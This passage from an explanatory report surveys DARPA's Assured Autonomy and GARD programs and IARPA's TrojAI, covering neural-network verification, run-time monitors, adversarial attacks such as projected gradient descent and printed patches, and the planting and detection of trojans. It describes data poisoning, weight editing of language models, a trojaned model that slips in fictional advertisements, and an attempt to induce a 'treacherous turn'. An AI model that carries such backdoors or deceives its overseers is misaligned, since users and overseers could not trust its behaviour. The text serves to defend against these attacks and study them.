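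Simulation can explore some of those conditions, but it doesn't provide proof. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) described runway scenarios in a programming language made for the purpose and tested Boeing's experimental taxiing network on them. They sorted the failures into distinct types, confirmed the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. DARPA named the Berkeley team's toolkit, VerifAI, among the successes of the first phase.

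### Monitors and a simple backup

If fog settles on the runway, the proof no longer applies, because the generator produced no images of fog, and the network may report a badly wrong position. Run-time assurance deals with such cases by adding a monitor that checks the system as it operates and a backup controller simple enough to trust. If the monitor raises an alarm, the backup takes over. For a taxiing aircraft, the backup can be a command to brake.

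A monitor can check whether the camera image is unlike anything in the training data. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes two other checks, one on the network's output, which may be out of bounds or inconsistent, and one on the vehicle's state, such as its position on the runway. Collins wanted several different kinds of monitor but few unnecessary stops, which are hazardous on a busy runway.

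In DARPA's account of the live aircraft tests, the monitors detected an obstacle, and the aircraft steered around it. When testers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. Collins reported that in a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform, the monitors kept the system safe despite a simulated defect in the network. On the off-road vehicle, HRL combined a verified component that separates ground from obstacles in laser-scanner data with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model.

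These results show that the handover works in staged cases. DARPA did not report detection rates or false-alarm counts, which a certifying authority would need. Neema said important work remained before the technology was fit for real-world use.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a chain of reasoning that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that it will stay on the runway. Three smaller claims, each with its own evidence, could support it: the network steers safely on images of the kind the generator produces (a proof), the monitor detects other images (test results), and the aircraft can stop in time after an alarm (braking measurements).

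If dirt covers the lens, the proof no longer applies, and the top claim depends entirely on the monitor and the brakes. The program's goal was software that would re-evaluate the argument this way during operation. Neema's illustrative target was an assurance case with 10 pieces of conditional evidence in the first phase and 1,000 in the third. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes the Collins demonstration, in which the team built the assurance case from a formal model of the system's architecture so that a computer could check the argument's structure.

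Writing an assurance case exposes gaps, because each claim needs support. It cannot fill those gaps, and a well-organized argument may still rest on a weak test. The same caution applies to the safety cases that some AI companies have since begun to write.

### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to this program's approach is that a proof covers only what somebody can specify and model. For example, neither the generator's images nor the two properties that Katz and colleagues proved include a person walking across the runway, and their equations of motion do not account for wet tarmac. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter, and offers the generator as a substitute. Proposals for general-purpose AI with guaranteed safety face the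 same difficulty on a much larger scale.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) say that a direct proof about a taxiing aircraft's neural network, its camera and the weather is infeasible, so they model only the controller and the aircraft's motion. They first check that these would be safe if the network's estimates were perfect. They then mark every state in which the aircraft has left the runway and work backward to find which sequences of estimates could lead there.

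For example, if the aircraft is at the left edge and the network reports that it is on the right, the controller will steer further left and off the runway. The rule that remains after excluding all such sequences is the weakest assumption. The aircraft stays on the runway if the network obeys this rule, but might leave it otherwise. A monitor can enforce the rule regardless of the network's size or what the camera sees.

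The full rule compares the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with the true position, which is unknown during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter rule that uses only the estimates. It preserves the guarantee but also blocks some harmless sequences, so the aircraft stops more often than it needs to. They use the network's measured error rates to estimate how often the monitor would intervene.

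This is a good answer when the danger can be defined by position and speed and a safe fallback exists. It helps less with a danger that only the camera can reveal, such as the person on the runway. In its slides, Collins also questioned whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because stopping is simple and usually safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup has to be able to fly it. Members of the Collins and Boeing teams have tested run-time assurance in flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites their 2022 paper on the flight test of a collision-avoidance network that used it.

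### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a DARPA summary, lists a neural-network verification competition among the program's results. This is evidently VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020 and is the best public measure of what verifiers can do. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

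The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The overall percentage is flattering, since nearly a third of the questions concerned tiny networks with about 4,000 weights. Individual problem sets are more informative:

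| Problem set | Weights per network | Numbers in the input | Time allowed per question | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes on average | 60 of 60 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |
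| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

Verification tools have improved considerably since researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, when questions took from seconds to days and some runs never finished. Nine tools settled every question in the taxiing set, which tests whether the output of the joined network from Katz and colleagues stays within a margin of a simple linear formula.

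The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many of its inputs can vary than on how many weights it has. The verifiers could handle generators with up to 68 million weights because the generators took only five numbers as input. With photographs, every pixel may change slightly, and the verifier must determine whether any such change alters the label. DARPA's GARD program also pursued guarantees of this kind. On 60 of these image problems, which the proposers had deliberately weighted toward hard cases, the best tool solved 38.

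Networks in service would often be harder to verify. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes a taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million weights. Its color images contain 216,000 numbers, compared with 128 in the Stanford example. The competition does include a classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its questions let only a single pixel change. Those who proposed vision transformers for the competition cut them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights to make them tractable. Today's large language models, which are related to vision transformers, have billions of weights.

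The verifiers also make mistakes, which matters if their proofs are to serve as evidence in an assurance case. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that can be checked separately.

DARPA has kept funding work on the problem. A later program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, and DARPA again chose Vanderbilt and Carnegie Mellon among its teams. In a newer call, CLARA, DARPA seeks open-source software along similar lines. The reason, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, is that machine learning alone is still hard to explain and verify,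 which slows its adoption in critical military uses.

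## Robustness: DARPA's GARD program

GARD dealt with opponents who deliberately mislead a neural network by finding an input on which it fails and presenting it to the network, rather than with accidental errors such as those fog on a runway can cause. Researchers call an input altered to make a trained model go wrong an adversarial example. The program's launch statement, DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes a well-known case in which someone altered a stop sign in a way that no driver would misread, and a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

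### The worst allowed change

A classifier's accuracy on test photographs is an average, and an attacker does not have to settle for the average case. Adversarial robustness rates a model by the worst result that an attacker can force within stated limits:

robust loss = average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f is the network, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The attacker adds the change δ to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. If the attacker may make no change, the formula gives the ordinary average loss. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly, but for 60 of those 95 some allowed change would produce a wrong label. Its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%.

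The set Δ is part of the threat model, a statement of who or what causes the failure, what they can do, and what the defender can see and change. In most academic work, Δ contains every change below a certain size, such as those that alter no pixel's brightness by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. DARPA distinguished white-box attackers, who have the network and all its weights, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It also wanted teams to consider blind attackers, who cannot query the network and must build the attack on another one in the hope that it transfers.

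A white-box attack resembles training, except that it keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input pixels to increase the loss, rather than changing the weights to reduce it. The attacker changes the pixels in small steps, and after each step brings any pixel that has passed the allowed limit back within it. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, often needs only a few dozen steps.

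Robustness in this sense differs from reliability under ordinary change. Fog, a scratched lens or a new type of camera also alters a model's inputs, but nobody chose those changes to do damage, so engineers can estimate how common they are and measure accuracy across them. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD for this reason. When noise is the only threat, engineers can safely ignore inputs that would almost never occur by chance, but an attacker can produce such an input every time.

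### Surviving attacks and proving a limit

An empirical defense is one that known attacks have failed to break. The most successful is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. DARPA considered this promising because it works against any attack that stays within the chosen limit on changes to the image, but noted that it was slow and that other types of change still fooled the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack does not show that stronger attacks will also fail, and that such attacks had later broken many defenses that looked sound.

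A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within some limit alters the answer. The verifiers that Assured Autonomy supported can supply such proofs, but in 2019 no exact verifier could cope with networks much beyond 100,000 units. Cohen and colleagues wanted proofs for networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. Their method, randomized smoothing, treats the network as a black box:

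1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is σ.
2. Let the network classify every copy. (It has to have trained on noisy images, or it will do badly at this.)
3. Return the label that wins most often.
4. From the winner's share, pA, and the runner-up's share, pB, calculate a distance R within which the answer cannot change:

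R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The proof assumes only that the network gives label A to 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that meet this condition, the one that gives A to the smallest share of the shifted copies has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift. With two labels, that share is Φ(1.28 − |δ|/0.5), where |δ| is the length of the shift and Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. It is 75% for a shift of 0.3 and falls to half at 0.64, so any classifier that meets the condition still gives A to most of the copies when the shift is smaller than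 0.64. No larger radius can be proved without knowing more about the network.

The length |δ| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. With a length of 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color photograph, the change would be less than half a level per value, too small for anyone to see.

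In practice, software can only estimate the two shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They certified 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Certified distance | Correct, with a certificate | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
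| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that distance. More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 67% to 44%.

GARD did not fund Cohen's 2019 paper on randomized smoothing. Cohen had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, and the paper appeared before DARPA named GARD's teams, so the program could only build on the method. Randomized smoothing suited GARD's aims well, since DARPA wanted its theory teams to produce defenses with performance bounds for stated threats. The method also makes GARD's exclusion of noise seem less clear-cut, because it turns reliability under random noise into a guarantee against an attacker.

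### What DARPA asked for and how it kept score

DARPA objected that each existing defense stopped one attack but failed against the next. It therefore wanted defenses against whole classes of threat, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and tests built around realistic scenarios. Every team that built defenses had to work on still images and at least one of audio and video. The tests were to start with single sensors, move on to several cameras, and then combine different types of sensor, such as sound with video. Meanwhile, the attackers were to gain resources and, in the last phase, full access to the model.

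The main score compares three accuracies. N is the model's accuracy with no attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense:

defense score = (M − P) / (N − P)

A second score replaces N with B, the accuracy that an existing defense achieves under the same attack. A value above 1 means the new defense beats the existing one. DARPA suggested adversarial training as the existing defense. It also planned to weigh computing time, energy use and the kinds of error a defense made.

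Both scores depend heavily on the choice of attack and old defense. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation of the program's testbed, gives figures for a network that labels overhead photographs. The network is 93% accurate, but an attack that makes faint changes to the photographs cuts that to 6%. JPEG compression, a routine way to shrink image files, raises accuracy to 40%. The defense score is (40 − 6) / (93 − 6), or 0.39, which exceeds the 0.3 that DARPA required for images in the first phase. But this attack was built against the undefended network and did not account for compression. Against a patch that covers up to a quarter of the picture, compression lowered accuracy from 23% to 21%, for a score just below zero.

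The second score is also flawed, because it can depend more on how weak the old defense is than on how strong the new one is. If compression were the old defense in the first of these tests, a perfect new defense would score (93 − 6) / (40 − 6), or 2.6, and miss the final target of 3. For audio and video, DARPA set the final target at 100, which a defense can reach only if the old one recovers less than about one percentage point.

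### The teams

Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, took over from Siegelmann as program manager shortly before the work began. In episode 6 of an Open Source Initiative podcast, he said the program had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the research, mainly on algorithms, he said, while companies did most of the work on testing.

Intel led one team as prime contractor, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award. The team checked the output of object detectors for coherence in space, time and meaning. For example, if a detector reports a bus in one frame of a video but not in the next, the detection is more likely to be the result of an attack than a real bus. DARPA (2021) credited Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the testbed, software, data and training material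 that it released to the public.

### Armory and attackers who adapt

Two Six Technologies' testbed, Armory, runs attacks against a defended model in a fixed set of scenarios. Each scenario specifies the data, a starting model, and the attacker's aim and abilities. In the overhead-photograph scenario, a person watches the system passively or not at all, so the attacker may make any change that would escape a quick glance. In the speech scenario, any added sound must be at least 20 decibels quieter than the speech. In another scenario, the attacker can tamper with a traffic-sign classifier's training data. Such tampering can plant a trojan, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI program.

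Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library of attacks and defenses. IBM released the toolbox before GARD, and Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the program "made it better" (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). He wanted developers to use the toolbox while building a model and testers to use Armory afterward, when deciding whether to trust the model.

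The hardest part of such testing is attacking a defense as a clever opponent would. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, recommends adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense in order to break it. Weak standard attacks yield no reliable conclusion because a defense can defeat them by accident without removing the underlying weakness, for example by scrambling the calculation that shows the attacker which way to change the pixels.

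JPEG compression can stall an attack because it rounds numbers. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded result, so the attacker's calculation returns zero. An adaptive attacker gets around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, which cover simulated street scenes, leave the entries for compression against one patch attack blank because the testbed's version of compression did not support the attacker's calculation. Leaving them blank was the right choice, since a number would probably have overstated the defense's effectiveness.

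Armory's scenarios are meant to include adaptive attacks on the teams' defenses, but GARD used only published attacks, so the testbed team had to adapt those. This let the program avoid building weapons, but it somewhat weakened the tests, because the attack that breaks a new defense is often new as well.

Google Research supplied the teaching material, a set of deliberately broken defenses that DARPA called "test dummies". Each uses a common defense idea and contains a flaw for students to find. When it released them, DARPA explained that researchers often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then found that it failed against a minor variation.

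### Patches that anyone can print

The standard objection to research on small changes to images is that real attackers do not work that way. Someone who can edit individual pixels inside a car's computer has already broken into it and has easier ways to cause a crash. An attacker by the road can put up a sticker, which can be visible as long as it looks harmless or stays up long enough. DARPA took this view in its call for proposals, saying that the field's measures of robustness were often too simple to matter for security.

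The numbers support the objection. A patch that covers a tenth of a 224 × 224 photograph and alters each value there by half its range makes a change of length about 61, which is nearly a hundred times the radius in the worked example and far beyond any certificate in the table above. Small changes are a poor description of what an enemy would do, but they are still useful for research. They are easy to define, which makes proofs possible, and a model that changes its answer after an invisible alteration has plainly not learned what people assume it has.

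*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes MITRE's collection of photographs of 60 printed patches made to fool object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture and label them. Each patch was meant to make one of three detectors detect something that was not there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Software optimized each patch over many random backgrounds, sizes and rotations so that it would still work after printing. In summer 2019, 20 volunteers photographed the prints, each ten inches across, in public places, producing 1,011 pictures. This was before GARD's teams started, though DARPA lists the dataset among the program's products.

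The patches were much less effective in the real world. When the researchers pasted them into digital images, each detector detected the intended object in 23% to 50% of cases if the patch had been made for that detector. In the photographs, the figures were 17%, 6% and 3%. Producing any false object was far easier than producing a particular one, and patches made for the same detector did so in 20% to 43% of photographs. Patches worked much better when they filled more of the picture. They usually filled about 2% of it, but patches made for Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors, produced the intended object in all 11 photographs where they filled more than a tenth.

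Braunegg and colleagues also tested defenses. They trained a second detector to find patches in artificial images, and it found the patches in the photographs with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Another version, trained on squares and circles of random noise, also scored 0.94 when it learned to recognize ordinary objects as well. Both had probably learned to spot loud, colorful shapes, and Braunegg and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could defeat this approach with a patch that blends into its surroundings.

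The patches in MITRE's APRICOT photographs are fixed, so the photographs cannot be used to test a defense against an attacker who adapts to it. The later Dynamic APRICOT instead has photographs of green screens in 15 scenes, taken from several distances, heights and angles, with data on the lighting. Software can insert any patch the attacker designs and render it roughly as a print would look. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the strongest attack made the detector see the intended object in 99% of 100 tests, and JPEG compression did not change that figure. Part of the gap between this 99% and the 17% for the volunteers' prints comes from differences between the tests, chiefly that this attack could tailor the patch to the scene. Even so, tests on fixed photographs may understate a threat.

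Other researchers have extended this work. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which presents a method for detecting patches, added pixel-accurate outlines of every patch in APRICOT. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) is a larger test for object detectors, built from images with realistic lighting, distances and obstructions. Its software lets an attacker calculate gradients through the whole process of placing a patch in the scene, so the attack can adapt.

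### What the scores show

Armory's public figures for the other scenarios show the same pattern. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* cover the tracking of several objects in simulated video. The table gives one patch attack per task and a simple compression defense:

| Task | No attack | No attack, with defense | Attack | Attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling actions in video, patch on 10% of the frame | 92% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
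| Labeling land from radar and optical images, patch on 5% of one | 58% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Finding objects in satellite images | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Finding objects in street scenes, with a depth sensor | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Tracking several objects in video | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The first two rows give accuracy. The others use scores from 0 to 1 that fall when the system misses objects or reports false ones. In the last row, even with no attack, the defended tracker scored lower than the undefended tracker did under attack. In the second row, having two sensors did not protect the system, because a patch on either the radar or the optical image was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Some of these tests used only 20 samples, so small differences mean little.

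Compression did help the video classifier against faint changes. One attack reduced its accuracy from 92% to zero, and compression brought it back to 81% when the changes were smallest, but only to 23% when they were nearly four times as large. Compression removes much of a faint pattern but leaves a bold patch largely intact. In speech recognition, compression increased errors even when the changes were faint. One attack raised the share of wrong words from 10% to 46%, and MP3 compression raised it further to 53%.

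These results are for off-the-shelf defenses used as baselines. Armory's pages do not give scores for the defenses that GARD's teams built, so they do not show which of them held up against adaptive attacks or how close any came to the final target of 0.95. In March 2024, Matt Turek, by then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses against both noise patterns and physical attacks, but he gave no figures in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The public evidence for GARD's testing tools is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its defenses.

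Draper told the Open Source Initiative that a more robust system always gives up a little accuracy, and that he did not expect any single defense to remain perfect. He also said that practice had moved ahead of theory. Cryptographers can state how much security a longer key adds, but nobody could yet say how much a defense adds to a model.

### After GARD

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the program was ending. DARPA handed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the Defense Department, and planned a related program for military systems. Draper hoped that IBM and Two Six Technologies would maintain the public tools. Two Six Technologies has since reworked Armory into a more flexible library for general use. The original is reserved for the program's performers, according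 to the notice on Ecosyste.ms' *GARD-Armory*.

Proofs of robustness still cover mostly small images and small changes. In the 2026 verification competition, the best tool could not resolve a fifth of the questions about small photographs, which contain about a fiftieth as many numbers as a standard ImageNet picture. Randomized smoothing works on larger networks, but extra computing power does little to increase the distance it can certify. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies certify a distance of only about four standard deviations of the noise, and the required number of copies rises steeply beyond that.

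Attacks through the camera also remain a concern for vehicles. Researchers continue to test driving systems in simulation with disturbed images while the other sensors work normally, and some now put the defense in a separate detector, outside the driving model, that raises an alarm. Such a detector is easy to add to a finished system. DARPA had ruled out projects that offered only detection because, in its view, spotting an attack does not fully solve the problem. A moving car, for example, still has to find out what is on the road after the alarm.

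## Trojans: IARPA's TrojAI program

GARD's attackers alter a network's inputs, but someone with access to a network during training can choose in advance how it will fail. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of an attacker who adds a few photographs to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier. The photographs show stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The network learns to classify ordinary stop signs correctly but to misclassify any that have a yellow square. The attacker can then cause the failure at any intersection by putting a yellow sticker on the stop sign.

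A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. According to IARPA, the trigger must be rare in normal use so that failures don't make users suspicious, and ideally the attacker can produce it on demand. It can be an ordinary object. In IARPA's example, a classifier tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, and a trojan makes it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

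### Trojans, errors and accidents

A trojan can be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake by a network's behavior alone. A network that keeps confusing two traffic signs may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples are even more similar to trojans, because in both cases a small patch can change the network's answer. But the maker of an adversarial example searches a finished network for a weakness that training left by accident, whereas whoever makes a trojan puts the weakness in deliberately.

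Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. If the cows in the training photographs always stand on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

These distinctions mattered for the tests because the testers had to know which models were clean. They trained the models to high accuracy, which limited ordinary errors, and made them as robust to adversarial examples as practical, so that a small patch would be less likely to work as a trigger by accident. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the program, and teams had to build filters to remove them.

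### A model from an outside supplier

TrojAI's threat model concerns an organization that buys a model, or downloads one from a public repository, and has to decide whether to use it. The attacker may be the supplier, an insider at the supplier, or an outsider who tampered with the supplier's data. The defender can read the finished network's weights and run inputs through it, but knows little or nothing about the training data or process.

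An attacker can plant a trojan in several ways. Most published attacks poison the training data, and Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with only 0.005% of the data poisoned. Large datasets are often spread over many websites, so an attacker can buy an expired web domain and put altered files where developers still expect the originals. Someone with access to the weights can edit them directly. The BadEdit technique needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to plant triggers in language models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, and the triggers often worked nearly every time. Anyone can also download an open model, train a trojan into it, and upload the result under a similar name.

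The program left out most work on finding poisoned examples in a dataset, since the buyer does not have the dataset. It also left out trojans hidden in a network's design instead of its weights, because a buyer can find those more easily by comparing the design with the published original.

The threat is still largely hypothetical. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in real attacks, and that running the program's detectors on models from public repositories had not turned up any coordinated attack. The known incidents involved cruder methods. Some models in public repositories carried ordinary malicious code, and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. The argument for the program is that attackers will have more to gain as organizations put AI into critical systems, and that defenses take years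 to build. That justifies research, but a detector's alarms are harder to trust because trojans are rare.

### How the testers built and scored a round

To score a detector, the testers needed to know which models had trojans, so they trained their own. They made 19,264 over the course of the program, about half of them with trojans. These ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion weights. Another 28,235 models were not used in any round, either because they were surplus or because their accuracy or their trojan was inadequate. NIST also released these, and warned in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* that they might be unfit for their stated purpose.

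The testers published some of each round's models, labeled as clean or trojaned, as a training set. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, so they could in principle tune their detectors to NIST's hidden test set by trial and error. The testers usually kept a separate holdout set to check for this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams had also met the target on the holdout models, and concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set.

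At first the main score was cross-entropy. The detector assigns each model a probability of having a trojan, and the penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A detector that assigns every model a 50% chance gets an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. One confident mistake could spoil a good result. The penalty for giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan is 2.3, and for 99.9% it is 6.9. Teams therefore learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent a lot of time adjusting them.

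The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It measures how well a detector separates the two groups, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns.

The rounds also shrank, from 1,200 models in the first, 1,000 of them for training, to 24 in the language-model round of April 2024. Large models are expensive to make, but the testers also deliberately cut the training sets because a real buyer would rarely have hundreds of similar models to compare.

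### From traffic signs to language models

In the image rounds, which began in June 2020, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes. To plant a trojan, they added a colored polygon to some of the pictures and changed the labels. Later triggers worked only under certain conditions, such as on one type of sign, in one part of the picture, or in one color. To teach a network such a condition, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and left their labels correct. Another kind of trigger changed the color of the whole picture, as a sepia filter does, which was a problem for detectors designed to find a compact patch.

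In 2021 the program moved on to text, with models that judge whether a passage is positive or negative, pick out names, or answer questions about it. The triggers were words or short phrases. Common phrases were easy to overlook but could set off the trojan by accident when they appeared in ordinary text. Unusual combinations of words seldom did this, but they looked odd to a reader.

The testers added object detectors in 2022. In one example, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that zebra while it still finds all the others in the picture. The testers also built trojaned models that detect malicious PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. For these, they altered only features that an attacker could change without breaking the file.

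Reinforcement-learning agents followed in 2023. In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green goal without stepping into lava. The testers trained it partly in the normal game and partly in a version that distorted its view of the grid and reversed the reward, so that it earned points by entering lava. The trained agent went to the goal when its view was normal and walked into lava when the distortion appeared. In a later version, the trigger was a cross of lava squares, which could occur naturally, so the attacker did not need access to the agent's sensors. The testers also tried and failed to get an agent to develop by itself what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it.

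The first language-model round, in April 2024, used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses. This made detection too easy, because a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete "mercury" with the rest of the phrase, although that sequence is rare in ordinary text. For the next round, in October 2024, the testers planted a change in behavior instead of a fixed response. In one case, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to the question. The model also made up advertisements that were not in its training data.

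### Weight analysis

A trojan changes a network's weights, so a detector can look for traces of it there without running the network. The program's teams generally did this in four steps:

1. Collect similar models, some clean and some with trojans, with labels saying which is which.
2. Reduce each model to a list of summary numbers. For each layer, these may include the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and measures of how strongly the layer can amplify its input.
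3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for a new model and have the classifier estimate the probability of a trojan.

The team at the University of California, San Diego explained why one common kind of trojan can be detected from the weights in a network's last layer. Each label has its own row of weights there, which converts the previous layer's outputs into that label's score. If the trigger has to turn every kind of sign into "speed limit", the "speed limit" row must produce a high score for the features of every sign. When the previous layer's outputs are never negative, as in most common designs, that row accumulates unusually large positive weights. A standard statistical test for outliers can then identify the row by the sum of its weights.

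Comparing weights across networks is difficult because the units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units and their connections doesn't change the network's outputs, so the 500th weight in one network may not correspond to the 500th in another. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. For networks that started from different random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. For networks that all started from the same pretrained model, the units were already lined up, and sorting made detection worse.

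Weight analysis is fast. In most rounds, the detector from the International Computer Science Institute took 10 to 50 minutes to process all the models. But the method needs a large set of labeled example models, and it works less well on large networks, where the trojan can be spread across many weights. It also gives the buyer a probability without any evidence to examine.

Teams looked for methods that needed fewer examples. One of the most successful was to train several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and then measure how far they differed from it. The students differed more when the model had a trojan, presumably because they had copied its normal behavior but not the hidden behavior.

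### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. The basic method predates TrojAI. Wang, Yao and colleagues presented it in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). For each label t, the software searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any image:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

minimize over m and p: average of L(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of m)

Here x is a clean image and f is the network. The mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 to 1, and p is the pattern of replacement colors. The loss L is small when the network gives the altered image x′ the label t. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask. The software starts with a random mask and pattern and improves them in small steps, much as GARD's attackers adjust an image's pixels, but the same mask and pattern must work on many images.

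Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed limit sign takes a large change to the images, but a small patch is enough in a trojaned network because training has made the network respond to it. A label with an unusually small mask is therefore suspect. Suppose a network has five labels, and the smallest masks that force them cover 60, 70, 75, 80 and 12 pixels. The median is 70, the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 58, and the median of those distances is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 14.8. The 12-pixel mask is 58 ÷ 14.8, or 3.9, of these units from the median. The usual cutoff is 2, so the software flags that mask's label as the trojan's target and returns the 12-pixel pattern as the likely trigger.

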